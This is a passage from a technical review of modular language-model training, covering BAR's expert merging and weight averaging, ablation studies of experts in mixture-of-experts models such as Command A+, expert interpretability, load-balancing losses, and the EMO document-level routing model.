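As in FlexOlmo, each expert trains in a temporary model beside a frozen anchor. In BAR, the anchor is a copy of the assistant model's feed-forward blocks. The new expert starts from the weights the model had before it was trained as an assistant, so that the behavior learned in that training doesn't constrain the expert.

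Unlike FlexOlmo, BAR unfreezes the shared parameters in stages. The shared parameters include the output layer, which scores every possible next token. The learning rate in the table sets how far each training step can move the weights.

| Stage | Domains | What trains | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Mathematics, code | The expert only | 0.0009 |
| SFT | All four | Also the embeddings and the output layer | 0.0001 |
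| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code | Also the attention blocks and all other shared parameters | 0.0000006 |

The developer then puts the anchor and the four experts side by side in one model, averages the copies of the shared parameters, and trains only the router. Router training uses 5% of the SFT data, sampled from every domain. This takes little compute, but it requires pooling those samples, which FlexOlmo was designed to avoid. BAR therefore suits teams within one organisation better than hospitals that can't share records.

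The experts also need general SFT data alongside their own. After SFT on mathematics data alone, the mathematics expert scored 15.7 on chat, compared with 40.9 after SFT on both. Adding the general data lowered scores within the expert's own domain only slightly. The code expert scored 49.3 on code with the general data and 50.0 without it.

### Why freezing the shared parameters failed

FlexOlmo keeps its experts compatible by freezing everything they share. When Morrison and colleagues tried this in the later stages, it failed in two ways.

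The tool-use expert has to learn new tokens, such as markers that open a function call. Each token has a row of numbers in the embedding table, which represents it when the model reads it, and another in the output layer, which determines when the model writes it. The expert can't learn either row if the embedding table and output layer are frozen. With both frozen, it scored 20.3 on a function-calling test, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no tool-use training. With both unfrozen, it scored 46.4.

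Reinforcement learning for mathematics failed more completely. With the shared parameters frozen, the reward stayed flat throughout training. Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly changes a model's knowledge, which feed-forward blocks can store, while later training changes its behavior, including which earlier words it attends to. The experiment shows that some parameters outside the expert had to change for the reward to rise, but it doesn't test this explanation directly.

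Unfreezing the shared parameters solves the learning problem, but it leaves each expert with its own version of them. BAR averages these versions. Suppose one attention weight is 0.50 in the original assistant. Only reinforcement learning can change it, so it stays at 0.50 in the tool-use and safety experts and in an old code expert, none of which had reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changes it to 0.46 in a new code expert.

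| Expert | Weight, with the old code expert | Weight, with the new code expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Code | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Tool use | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Safety | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average, which all experts use | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The mathematics expert was trained to work with a weight of 0.54 but now runs with 0.50, as if its own reinforcement learning had never changed that weight. Replacing the code expert also changed the conditions in which the mathematics expert runs, although nobody edited that expert.

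The experts are therefore less independent than FlexOlmo's. If a developer deletes the code expert's feed-forward blocks from the finished model, a quarter of that expert's changes to the attention weights remain in the average, and the router is still the one trained with it. To remove the expert fully, the developer would have to average the other experts' copies of the shared parameters again and retrain the router, which is possible only if someone has kept those copies. Ai2's model card, *BAR*, lists a separate download for every expert, so anyone can do this for this model.

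*MixtureKit* (2025) makes a similar objection to Branch-Train-MiX (BTX), the earlier method that also averages attention layers, arguing that the assembled model loses the flexibility and interpretability of one whose experts stay intact. It also describes Branch-Train-Stitch, which freezes every expert model and trains only small connecting layers between the experts and a central model. This keeps the experts intact, but the system has to store several complete models.

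### When averaging works

The averaging did little visible harm. The mathematics expert scored 55.8 on mathematics in its temporary model, and the combined model scored 56.2. Scores fell from 50.4 to 49.9 on code, from 46.4 to 45.6 on tool use and from 94.6 to 94.0 on safety. Ai2 described the averaging as working "surprisingly well" in its announcement of *Train Separately, Merge Together*.

This is surprising because averaging whole models failed badly in the same study. When Morrison and colleagues trained a whole model for each domain and averaged the weights, the result scored 36.9 overall without mid-training. With mid-training, it scored 6.5 overall and 0.0 on MMLU. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) calls this kind of failure merging collapse.

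If n models start from the same weights θ₀, and training changes them by Δ₁ to Δₙ, their average is

θ = θ₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n.

Averaging n models shrinks each model's change to 1/n of its size and adds the other models' changes to it. A skill therefore survives only if that fraction of the change gives most of the benefit and the other changes don't interfere.

In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gradually moved a model's weights towards those of each of six specialists. Understanding of business material improved mostly near the start. General reasoning improved little, or got worse, until the weights were close to the specialist's. Averaging all the models recovered 24% of the specialists' average gain, and the best merging method recovered 42%.

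Those specialists had gone through large-scale SFT and then reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) used specialists trained by reinforcement learning alone. The best merges recovered about 99% of the gains with 8-billion-parameter models and 87% with 1.7-billion-parameter models. *Train4Merge* (2026) found that reinforcement learning moves a model less far from its starting point than SFT does, which supports the explanation that specialists merge better when they have changed less. *Will it Merge?* (2026) points instead to how much the original model already knew about the task. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that already knows most of a task may need to change less.

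BAR can average its attention blocks safely, probably because their weights change only during reinforcement learning, at a learning rate 1,500 times lower than in mid-training. The feed-forward blocks, which change most, stay separate. If a domain needs large changes to attention, averaging might not preserve them.

### Results against retraining

Morrison and colleagues evaluated the models on 19 benchmarks in seven categories. The overall score is the average of the seven category scores, which cover knowledge and reasoning as well as the five categories in the table.

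| System | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| BTX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Further training of the assistant | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
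| Retraining with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |
| Averaging without mid-training | 36.9 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 |
| Averaging with mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |

BAR beat retraining without mid-training by 1.3 points, but its mathematics and code experts each received up to 50 billion tokens of mid-training that the retrained model did not receive. Retraining with mid-training is the closer comparison, and it beat BAR by 1.4 points, mainly because of its code results. BAR's result is still impressive if a developer can't repeat the original training.

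The results give less support to the claim that BAR wins by avoiding forgetting. Morrison and colleagues argue that in ordinary training, late reinforcement learning on mathematics and code erodes the safety behaviour learned earlier. But the model that was simply trained further scored 93.1 on safety, less than a point below BAR. The model retrained with mid-training scored 3.6 points below BAR, a larger gap but not a severe one. The bigger differences are in mathematics and code, where the lack of mid-training may matter more than forgetting.

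BAR is also much larger than the retrained models. Ai2's *Flex public 7B 1T* gives a total of 33 billion parameters for a model of the same design with seven experts. Each expert has about 4.3 billion parameters, so BAR, with five experts, has about 24 billion. It scored 49.1 with all five experts running for every token, which takes more than three times as much computation as an undivided 7-billion-parameter model.

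| Experts active per token | BAR's overall score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 |
| 2 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 36.8 |
| 4 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 49.1 |

With one active expert, BAR does about as much computation per token as the retrained models, and it scores slightly below the assistant it started from. With four active experts it scores nearly as well as with five, but with three or fewer its mathematics and code scores fall sharply. The study has no 24-billion-parameter model for comparison, either undivided or a jointly trained mixture of experts, so we don't know how much of BAR's performance comes from its modular training rather than its size. BTX is a fairer comparison because it also had five experts, all active.

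The model also grows with every new domain. Compressing the experts might help, as FlexMoRE did for FlexOlmo. However, Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) notes that reasoning-heavy tasks need larger compressed experts than knowledge tasks do, and two of BAR's four experts are for mathematics and code.

### Swapping the code expert

To test an update, Morrison and colleagues built BAR with an old code expert and then with a new one, keeping the other experts fixed. The new expert was trained on better mid-training and SFT data and also went through reinforcement learning.

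| Category | With the old code expert | With the new code expert |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 33.4 | 49.9 |
| Mathematics | 56.6 | 56.2 |
| Tool use | 45.9 | 45.6 |
| Safety | 94.3 | 94.0 |
| Knowledge | 28.8 | 28.4 |
| Reasoning | 31.3 | 30.8 |
| Chat | 36.8 | 38.7 |

The combined model's code score rose by 16.5 points, and no other category fell by more than half a point. The detailed scores in the paper's appendix imply a gain closer to 15 points. On its own, the new expert scored 20.7 points higher than the old one, so most of its improvement carried over to the combined model. Replacing the mathematics expert with a version that added reinforcement learning raised the combined model's mathematics score by 13 points and left the other categories nearly unchanged.

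This is the strongest test so far of updating a skill rather than a fact. The developer replaced one expert, retrained the small router, and got the intended improvement with almost no visible side effects. But a category average can stay the same while many individual answers change, if the gains and losses cancel out. Harmon and colleagues therefore count changes question by question, and nobody has published such a count for BAR.

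### What an update costs

Morrison and colleagues say that the training needed for updates grows linearly with the number of domains for BAR and quadratically for retraining. Suppose that training on one domain is one unit of work, and that a developer updates each of four domains once, at different times. BAR takes four expert runs, or 4 units. Retraining processes all four domains at every update, which takes 4 × 4, or 16 units. With ten domains, the totals are 10 and 100 units.

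Retraining once, after all four updates are ready, also takes 4 units. BAR saves the most when teams finish at different times and users need each improvement quickly.

The calculation also leaves out some training computation. A BAR run takes more computation than the same training in an undivided model, because every layer has two feed-forward blocks. Each update also requires new router training. Switching to a better anchor requires retraining every expert, so a developer who wants to move to a newer base model loses the savings.

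Besides retraining, another alternative to BAR is distillation, in which a single model learns to imitate separately trained specialists. DeepSeek-V4 was made this way, and Xie and colleagues also list GLM-5 and Kimi K3. To update one skill, a developer can retrain one specialist and repeat the distillation. Xie and colleagues found that distillation could take as little as 18 to 26 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, not counting the time to generate the specialists' answers. The compute-heavy part of an update would then grow linearly, as with BAR, and the final model would not get any bigger.

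Distillation can also work when specialists have diverged too far for their weights to be averaged. Liang and colleagues used it to recover 97% of their specialists' average gain, more than twice as much as merging recovered. But each round of distillation retrains all the weights and can disturb any skill. In their final stage, general reasoning improved while two other skills fell by about a point. The finished model also has no separate code expert that could be removed.

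### Whether the experts interfere

Morrison and colleagues conclude that the experts don't interfere with one another, citing mathematics and code scores that hold steady as more experts are added. Their detailed results are more mixed. In the next table, each row adds one expert to the model above it. GSM8K contains school-level word problems and MATH contains harder competition problems. The last column comes from a test of whether the model answers harmless requests that look suspicious.

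| Model | Chat | GSM8K | MATH | Safety | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 48.9 | 40.2 | 7.0 | 51.3 | 100.0 |
| + Mathematics | 43.4 | 75.8 | 40.0 | 69.5 | 98.8 |
| + Code | 38.5 | 79.8 | 37.3 | 72.4 | 98.8 |
| + Tool use | 40.6 | 80.6 | 32.4 | 74.9 | 98.8 |
| + Safety | 38.7 | 80.8 | 31.6 | 94.0 | 88.0 |

The score on MATH fell by 8.4 points as the other experts were added. The GSM8K score rose, so the average for mathematics fell only from 57.9 to 56.2. The exact size of the MATH drop is uncertain because the paper's tables give slightly different scores for what seem to be the same models. The mathematics expert scores 40.0 or 36.8 on MATH, and the final model scores 31.6 or 33.4, so the drop could be anywhere from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

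The chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, probably because the new experts lacked the reinforcement learning that had taught the original assistant to follow precise instructions. They started from weights that predated this training and never received it themselves. On IFEval, which tests this skill, the score fell from 77.8 to 66.0. Most of the chat loss doesn't come from experts interfering with one another, because each fully trained expert already scored between 38.1 and 42.5 when paired only with the anchor.

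Whatever the cause, adding these four experts makes the assistant worse at following instructions. The anchor was supposed to prevent this. Its feed-forward blocks are unchanged, but the model now mixes their output with that of four other experts and passes it through altered shared parameters. Retraining also lowered the chat score, though only to about 43 or 44.

Safety has the reverse problem, because the skill spreads beyond its expert. The safety score had already risen from 51.3 to 74.9 before the safety expert was added, probably because every expert's training includes general SFT data that teaches some refusals. A model rebuilt without the safety expert would therefore refuse fewer harmful requests than the full version, but still many more than the original assistant.

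## Whether the experts in a mixture-of-experts model are separate parts

Each expert in FlexOlmo and BAR has a clear specialty because people trained it on a chosen domain. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, nobody assigns specialties to the experts, and any specialization comes from gradient descent.

Command A+, a 2026 model from Cohere, has 128 experts per layer. It runs eight of them for each token, plus a shared expert that always runs. Although a token in an algebra problem uses so few experts, those eight aren't necessarily algebra experts, and deleting them wouldn't necessarily leave a model that can't do algebra but can still do everything else.

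The router's choices show which experts process a token, but not whether those experts are a separate part of the model. Other experts might have processed the token just as well, and the same experts may also process other kinds of text, such as poetry. An ablation test checks for separateness by switching off some experts and measuring what the model can no longer do.

### Busy experts and important experts

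Ablation tests would be unnecessary if routing statistics showed which experts matter. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether they do, using three models with 60 or 64 routed experts per layer. They ranked experts by four statistics, including how often the router picks an expert and how much weight it gives the experts it picks. At each of 200 tokens, they compared the model's loss with only the highest-ranked active expert in one layer switched off to its loss with only the lowest-ranked one switched off. If a statistic measures importance, switching off the highest-ranked expert should raise the loss more.

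They tested each statistic at five layers of each model, which makes 60 combinations. After correction for the number of tests, none reliably predicted the damage. The weight the router gave an expert at that particular token did slightly better, but only in the last layer of OLMoE.

The likely reason is redundancy. OLMoE runs eight experts per token. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight at one token in one of the first ten layers, the loss rose by an average of at most 0.083 nats (natural-log units), or about 9% higher perplexity. In the last layer the average rise was 0.431 nats, but most tokens were barely affected, and a minority accounted for nearly all of the increase.

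Each removal affected only one token and layer, so the results don't show that the model as a whole could lose seven eighths of its experts. With 200 tokens per test, small effects could also have been missed. But the results do show that a heavily used expert is not necessarily important.

Routing patterns are also hard to interpret. The router multiplies a token's internal vector h by a matrix P, so for any two tokens

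‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖,

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch a vector. Tokens with similar vectors must therefore get similar router scores. The reverse isn't true, because P can give similar scores to very different vectors. Xi Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, proved a tighter version of this bound and checked it in five models. They conclude that understanding expert specialisation is at least as hard as understanding how a model arranges its internal vectors, which is a long-standing open problem.

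When different models answered the same mathematics question, their patterns of expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than for different questions. In the deeper layers, texts on unrelated subjects could activate almost identical sets of experts while the model processed them, although the patterns differed once it began generating text.

### Switching off six families of experts

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Tony Salomone and colleagues at Transformer Lab ran an ablation test on Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active per token. They first recorded which experts the router chose for different kinds of text, then defined six families of 16 experts each, for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. Each family contained the experts with the highest "lift", which is roughly how much more the router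 uses an expert for that kind of text than for text in general.

The researchers decided on the families of experts, and the ability each should control, before switching anything off. This practice, called pre-registration, stops researchers from picking whichever families happen to give a clean result. To switch off a family, they set its router scores to minus infinity, so the router chose other experts instead.

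A family had to meet two conditions to count as a module. First, switching it off had to damage its own domain by more than the average damage from switching off 16 random experts, taken over about ten random draws, plus two standard deviations. Second, switching it off could damage any other domain of the same type (another language, or another skill) at most a third as much as its own. Salomone and colleagues call this condition selectivity. They applied both conditions to the measured averages and then, as a stricter test, to the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals.

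The table shows how much the loss rose, in nats, when they switched off each family.

| Family | Rise in its own domain | Threshold from random experts | Largest rise elsewhere | Passes on averages | Passes strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Yes, by 0.002 | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | No | No |
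| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Yes | No |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | No, by 0.009 | No |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | No | No |

Only the Arabic family passed the strict rule. Loss on Arabic text rose by 1.80 nats, which multiplied perplexity by about six, from 8.2 to 49. The rise of 0.43 in English was within the limit of 0.60, a third of the Arabic rise, but it still increased perplexity on English text by about half, which most users would notice. Some of that damage may come from losing any 16 experts, but even the best module in this model is far from cleanly removable.

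All the families except the general one damaged their own domain more than random experts did. The others failed because they damaged other domains too much, and for three of them the result depended on how Salomone and colleagues measured the damage.

The Spanish family looked selective on FLoRes-200, a collection of passages translated into many languages. But on Wikipedia articles, switching it off also raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43, almost exactly the limit. The Spanish and Arabic families share two of their 16 experts, but nobody has tested whether the shared experts are responsible. The main study used a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight. When Salomone and colleagues repeated the test with uncompressed weights, the Spanish family narrowly failed even on averages, and again only the Arabic family passed the strict rule.

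Whether the family of mathematics experts appeared selective depended on whether the model had to solve problems. Switching off the family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on MATH-500 and by 11 on the general questions of MMLU-Pro, so it was not selective by this measure. When Salomone and colleagues instead measured the loss on the correct answers, general questions were much less affected. They think that mathematics and general reasoning share some experts, and that predicting a short answer makes little use of them.

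For code, loss and accuracy diverged in the opposite way. Without the code family of experts, the model solved just as many HumanEval programming problems as before, but its loss rose by 1.29 on the text of programming problems and by 0.62 on the text of mathematics problems. These experts clearly help the model predict text about programming, but it is uncertain whether the model needs them to write programs.

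The accuracy figures come from single runs on small samples, with 25 problems from MATH-500, 60 from HumanEval and 80 from MMLU-Pro. A 16-point drop on MATH-500 is therefore four problems. The loss figures are more reliable because they come from 80 to 150 items per domain and have confidence intervals.

The method may also have missed some modules. For each family, Salomone and colleagues seem to have masked the experts with the same 16 numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in the next, so families chosen separately for each layer might have been more selective. To check that their method could detect modules, they applied it to Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which earlier research had found separate experts for languages and tasks. They found the same division in the router's choice of experts, but they don't report the effect of switching those experts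 off.

They suggest that languages separate more easily than skills because each has its own script and vocabulary, which the router can easily recognise. This explanation fits Arabic, but Chinese also has its own script, and the Chinese family clearly failed. One model and one successful family are too little evidence for a general rule.

Like Engmann and colleagues, they found that the most frequently used experts were not the most important. MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by about 11 points when they switched off up to 32 of the experts used most across all domains, the same drop as when they switched off just the 16 mathematics experts.

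### What a single expert does

A family of 16 experts for all of mathematics may be too broad a unit. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts specialise in much narrower tasks. In OLMoE, for example, they found an expert that closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX and another that completes rules from role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the names of Iranian provinces and districts.

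They labelled hundreds of experts automatically. For each expert, they gave a language model the 20 passages in which it changed the main model's internal vector most, along with the words it made more likely, and asked for a one-sentence description. They then had a language model use the description to tell ten new passages that activated the expert from ten that did not. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 means no missed passages and no false alarms.

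Next, they tested 30 experts in OLMoE on new sentences based on the labels. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", an expert for such phrases should run at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router chose the expert. The sentences written for other experts are more informative, because the tested expert didn't run at all in 80% of them.

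Herbst and colleagues also found that individual neurons are easier to interpret in a mixture of experts than in an undivided model. They tried to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code, from a single neuron's activity. This worked better inside experts, especially in models that run a small share of their experts for each token. OLMoE did better than OLMo-7B, an undivided model with about seven times as many active parameters. However, the researchers tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

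Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found weaker evidence that each expert has a single subject. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break a model's internal vectors into features that each tend to have one meaning, and sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. For each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. If an expert had a single subject, its 20 features would all be in one group, whereas random features would be spread over about 16.6 groups. The actual average was 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

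By this measure, a typical expert handles a collection of small, mostly unrelated subjects. Lasy and colleagues think this is efficient because subjects such as legal citations and cake recipes rarely occur in the same text, so one expert can process both with little risk of confusing them. Descriptions that listed several subjects predicted the router's choices better than descriptions based on which tokens an expert usually receives, scoring 0.49 against 0.30, but they were still far from perfect.

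The two studies disagree partly because Herbst and colleagues described the passages in which an expert has its strongest effect, while Lasy and colleagues looked at everything that leads the router to choose it. An expert might have its strongest effect when closing LaTeX brackets but also do many other jobs. A label that mentioned only the brackets would be accurate but incomplete, and an engineer who deleted the expert because of that label would lose the other jobs too. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative and checking them with ablations.

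Other evidence suggests partial specialisation. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) compared the directions of experts' vectors in six models and found that differences between experts were about as large as the variation within one expert. Even so, the expert the router chose suited the token slightly better than a substitute in all 39 comparisons, with the experts ranked above it held fixed. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) used experts simple enough for people to read directly, and 15% of them specialised in one of ten categories, such as time, geography or finance.

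### Why load balancing can prevent specialisation

Part of the problem comes from how developers train these models. Without any correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then improve faster and attract even more tokens, while the others go to waste. Developers prevent this with a load-balancing loss, which Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give as

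L = N · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N).

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. If each token uses one expert, an even spread gives a loss of 1 and an uneven one usually gives more.

The effect depends on which tokens are counted together. Training runs on many processors, and each usually handles a micro-batch of only a few texts. Suppose a model has four experts, and one micro-batch contains only code while another contains only news. The router splits code equally between experts 1 and 2, and news equally between experts 3 and 4. In the code batch, f and P are both (½, ½, 0, 0), so the loss is 4 × (¼ + ¼), or 2. The news batch also has a loss of 2. Training therefore pushes the router to send some code to experts 3 and 4, although each expert already gets a quarter of all the tokens.

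If the processors first pool their counts, every fᵢ is ¼. The loss for the code batch is then 4 × (¼ × ½ + ¼ × ½), or 1, and training no longer discourages the division.

Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods in models with up to 43 billion parameters. With balancing inside micro-batches, the router used almost the same experts for code, mathematics and literature, and no expert received more than 15% of the tokens in any domain. Many experts received more than 20% of the tokens in mathematics when the load was balanced across the whole batch. Balancing across the whole batch also made the models more capable. A model with 15 billion parameters scored 54.3% on the word problems of GSM8K, up from 48.1% with micro-batch balancing. The extra communication slowed training by less than 3%.

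A larger batch contains more text and more varied text, so Qiu and colleagues ran a control to separate the two effects. They calculated the balance from only as many tokens as a micro-batch holds, drawn at random from the whole batch. The perplexity was 8.04, the same as with the whole batch and lower than the 8.17 for ordinary micro-batches, so the benefit came from the variety of the text.

Xi Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose the vector for each token in a batch is μ + ξ, where μ is what all the tokens have in common and ξ is what is specific to that token. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that balancing pushes the router matrix towards giving every expert the same score for μ. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax or the choice of experts, so μ no longer affects routing. In a batch that contains only code, μ largely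 represents the fact that the text is code, so balancing trains the router not to choose experts on that basis.

### An earlier attempt to train for modularity

Varied batches allow experts to specialise by subject, but they don't require it. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, added a loss that directly encourages tokens to use distinct modules:

L = −H(m) + average of H(m | x).

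Here m is the module, x is a token, and H is entropy, which is high when probability is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated. Training lowers L by spreading the work in a batch evenly over all the modules while concentrating each token on a few of them. ModuleFormer applied this loss to attention heads as well as feed-forward experts.

When Shen and colleagues later trained the model further on Python code, they added a penalty on H(m), which concentrated the computation in fewer modules. They could then remove 40% to 50% of the parameters without lowering the score on HumanEval.

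Another experiment tested whether new modules could teach the model Vietnamese without English text in the training data. The old modules stayed frozen, but the router could still send English text to the new ones. The Vietnamese score rose from 58.4 to 68.0, and the English score fell from 80.9 to 74.5. A penalty that discouraged the router from using the new modules reduced the drop in English to about two points, but the Vietnamese score then reached only 63.0. Freezing the old modules therefore doesn't guarantee stable behaviour if the router can send their inputs to new ones.

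Shen and colleagues compared ModuleFormer mainly with undivided models, so the benefits may have come from using a mixture of experts at all. In their paper on EMO, Ryan Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer and found it no better than a standard mixture of experts. Their reproduction deteriorated badly when they kept fewer than 40% of the experts.

### EMO: one pool of experts per document

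Ryan Wang and colleagues, from Ai2 and the University of California, Berkeley, released EMO in May 2026. The words in a document are usually about the same subject, so during training the model must select experts for all of a document's tokens from one pool. Different documents can have different pools. Unlike FlexOlmo's method, this doesn't require anyone to label the documents or define the domains in advance.

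The router chooses the pool itself. It calculates its usual probabilities for every token in the document, averages them, and puts the d experts with the highest averages in the pool D. It then sets the probability of every other expert to zero and rescales the rest:

p̂(i) = p(i) / Σ p(j), summing over all experts j in D.

Suppose there are four experts and a pool of two, and that a medical document consists of only three tokens.

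| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| "patient" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "fever" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| "the", limited to the pool | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

Experts 1 and 2 have the highest averages, so they form the pool. If one expert runs per token, an ordinary router would send "the" to expert 4, which might process the word in every kind of text. EMO sends it to expert 1, so that expert learns to handle both medical terms and the common words in medical documents.

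Each layer of the EMO model has 127 experts to choose from and one that always runs. The model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active per token. Balancing expert use within each micro-batch would work against the pools, because it would push the tokens of a few documents to spread across all the experts. EMO therefore balances expert use across many documents, and training was unstable without this.

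The size of the pool also matters. Ryan Wang and colleagues first fixed it at 32 experts, but the model then worked well only with about that many. They then drew a random pool size for each document, from eight experts to all 127. MMLU scores rose from 29.6% to 33.7% with eight experts, from 36.6% to 37.0% with 32, and from 33.6% to 38.1% with all 127.

Ryan Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by which experts the router preferred, to see what the experts had learned. In a standard model trained on the same text, the groups corresponded to types of words, such as prepositions and proper names. In EMO, they corresponded to subjects, such as health, news reporting, and US politics. For example, almost every token in a health article falls into EMO's health group. In the standard model, the largest group of tokens from the same article is the one for words such as "the" and "your", which appear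 in texts on every subject.

### How well EMO works with most experts removed

In their main test, Ryan Wang and colleagues kept only the experts in each layer that were most relevant to one domain, such as physics or law. They chose these experts by running example questions through the model and ranking experts by average routing probability. A single example was enough to choose well if it included a few worked questions.

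| Experts kept | Drop in EMO | Drop in the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

A more elaborate method of choosing experts helped the standard model when many experts remained, but the model's scores still fell sharply with small subsets. This suggests that modularity has to come from training, since a better selection method can't find a medical module if the model doesn't have one. The standard model apparently also balanced its experts across many documents, so that balancing alone was not enough to make it modular.

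EMO is a small model with modest scores, which makes the drops look smaller than they are. On MMLU, it scored 42.8% with all its experts and 39.9% with 16 per layer. Guessing would score 25%, so the smaller version lost about a sixth of the full model's advantage over guessing. The averages also leave out the "other" category of miscellaneous questions, on which subsets of EMO did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. Ryan Wang and colleagues consider this natural for a modular model, since miscellaneous questions have no single relevant group of experts.

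With all its experts, EMO is close to the standard model but slightly worse on most tests.

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Ryan Wang and colleagues describe this as matching the standard model. The differences are small, but the standard model does better in four of the five comparisons. One possible reason is that several pools each have to learn to process words like "the".

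The researchers also tried adding the pools to a model already trained on a trillion tokens, for the last 50 billion tokens of its training. With a quarter of its experts, this model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO. Developers may therefore be able to make an existing model partly modular without retraining it from scratch.

In a first attempt at updating, researchers took 32 experts out of EMO, trained them further and put them back. The full model improved, though not to the level the 32 experts reached on their own. A complete update test would also check whether other abilities changed, which the researchers don't report.

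### Enough for a domain, or needed only there

The studies of EMO and Command A+ tested different things, so their results don't show that EMO succeeded where Command A+ failed. Ryan Wang and colleagues removed all experts except those for a given domain, which shows whether those experts are enough for the domain. Salomone and colleagues removed only a domain's experts, which shows whether that domain and others need them.

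A group of experts can pass the test of keeping only that group but fail the test of deleting it. Suppose groups A and B can each answer medical questions. Keeping only A is enough for medicine, but deleting A changes little because B can still answer the questions. If instead only A can do arithmetic, which both medicine and accounting require, keeping only A may still be enough for medicine, but deleting it would damage accounting as well.

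EMO's training encourages each pool of experts to be sufficient for its documents, but nothing in the loss penalises storing the same knowledge in several pools. For example, if an article about a casino's finances trains the business experts and a novel set in the same casino trains the fiction experts, both groups could store the rules of roulette.

There is some evidence that different domains use different experts in EMO. Ryan Wang and colleagues compared expert use across 24 subjects on a similarity scale where 1 means identical use. Most pairs of subjects scored above 0.6 in the standard model, while scores in EMO were mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers. But this is a routing statistic and has the weaknesses that Engmann and colleagues found. The poor results on miscellaneous questions are perhaps better evidence, because they show that a small subset of experts doesn't contain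 everything the model can do.

Someone who wants to run a medical assistant on a computer with little memory can load an eighth of the experts, if those are sufficient for medical questions, and needn't care what the others contain. Removing an ability requires a different test, which is whether the model loses the ability when the relevant experts are taken out. Ryan Wang and colleagues suggest that a product for children could leave out the experts associated with gambling or adult content, but they don't report removing a domain's experts and measuring what the remaining model can still do in that domain. They also propose monitoring a model for odd combinations, such as a mathematics question that activates creative-writing experts. Such a combination may be worth investigating, but an active expert may have had little effect on the answer.

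The case that experts can be removed is stronger for FlexOlmo, because only one expert trains on each owner's data. Other developers train some parameters so that they can delete them later. EMO might also do well in a removal test, since its experts seem to be divided by subject. Both EMO and its standard counterpart are free to download, so anyone could run the Command A+ test on both and compare the results.

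## Parameters set aside so that knowledge can be removed

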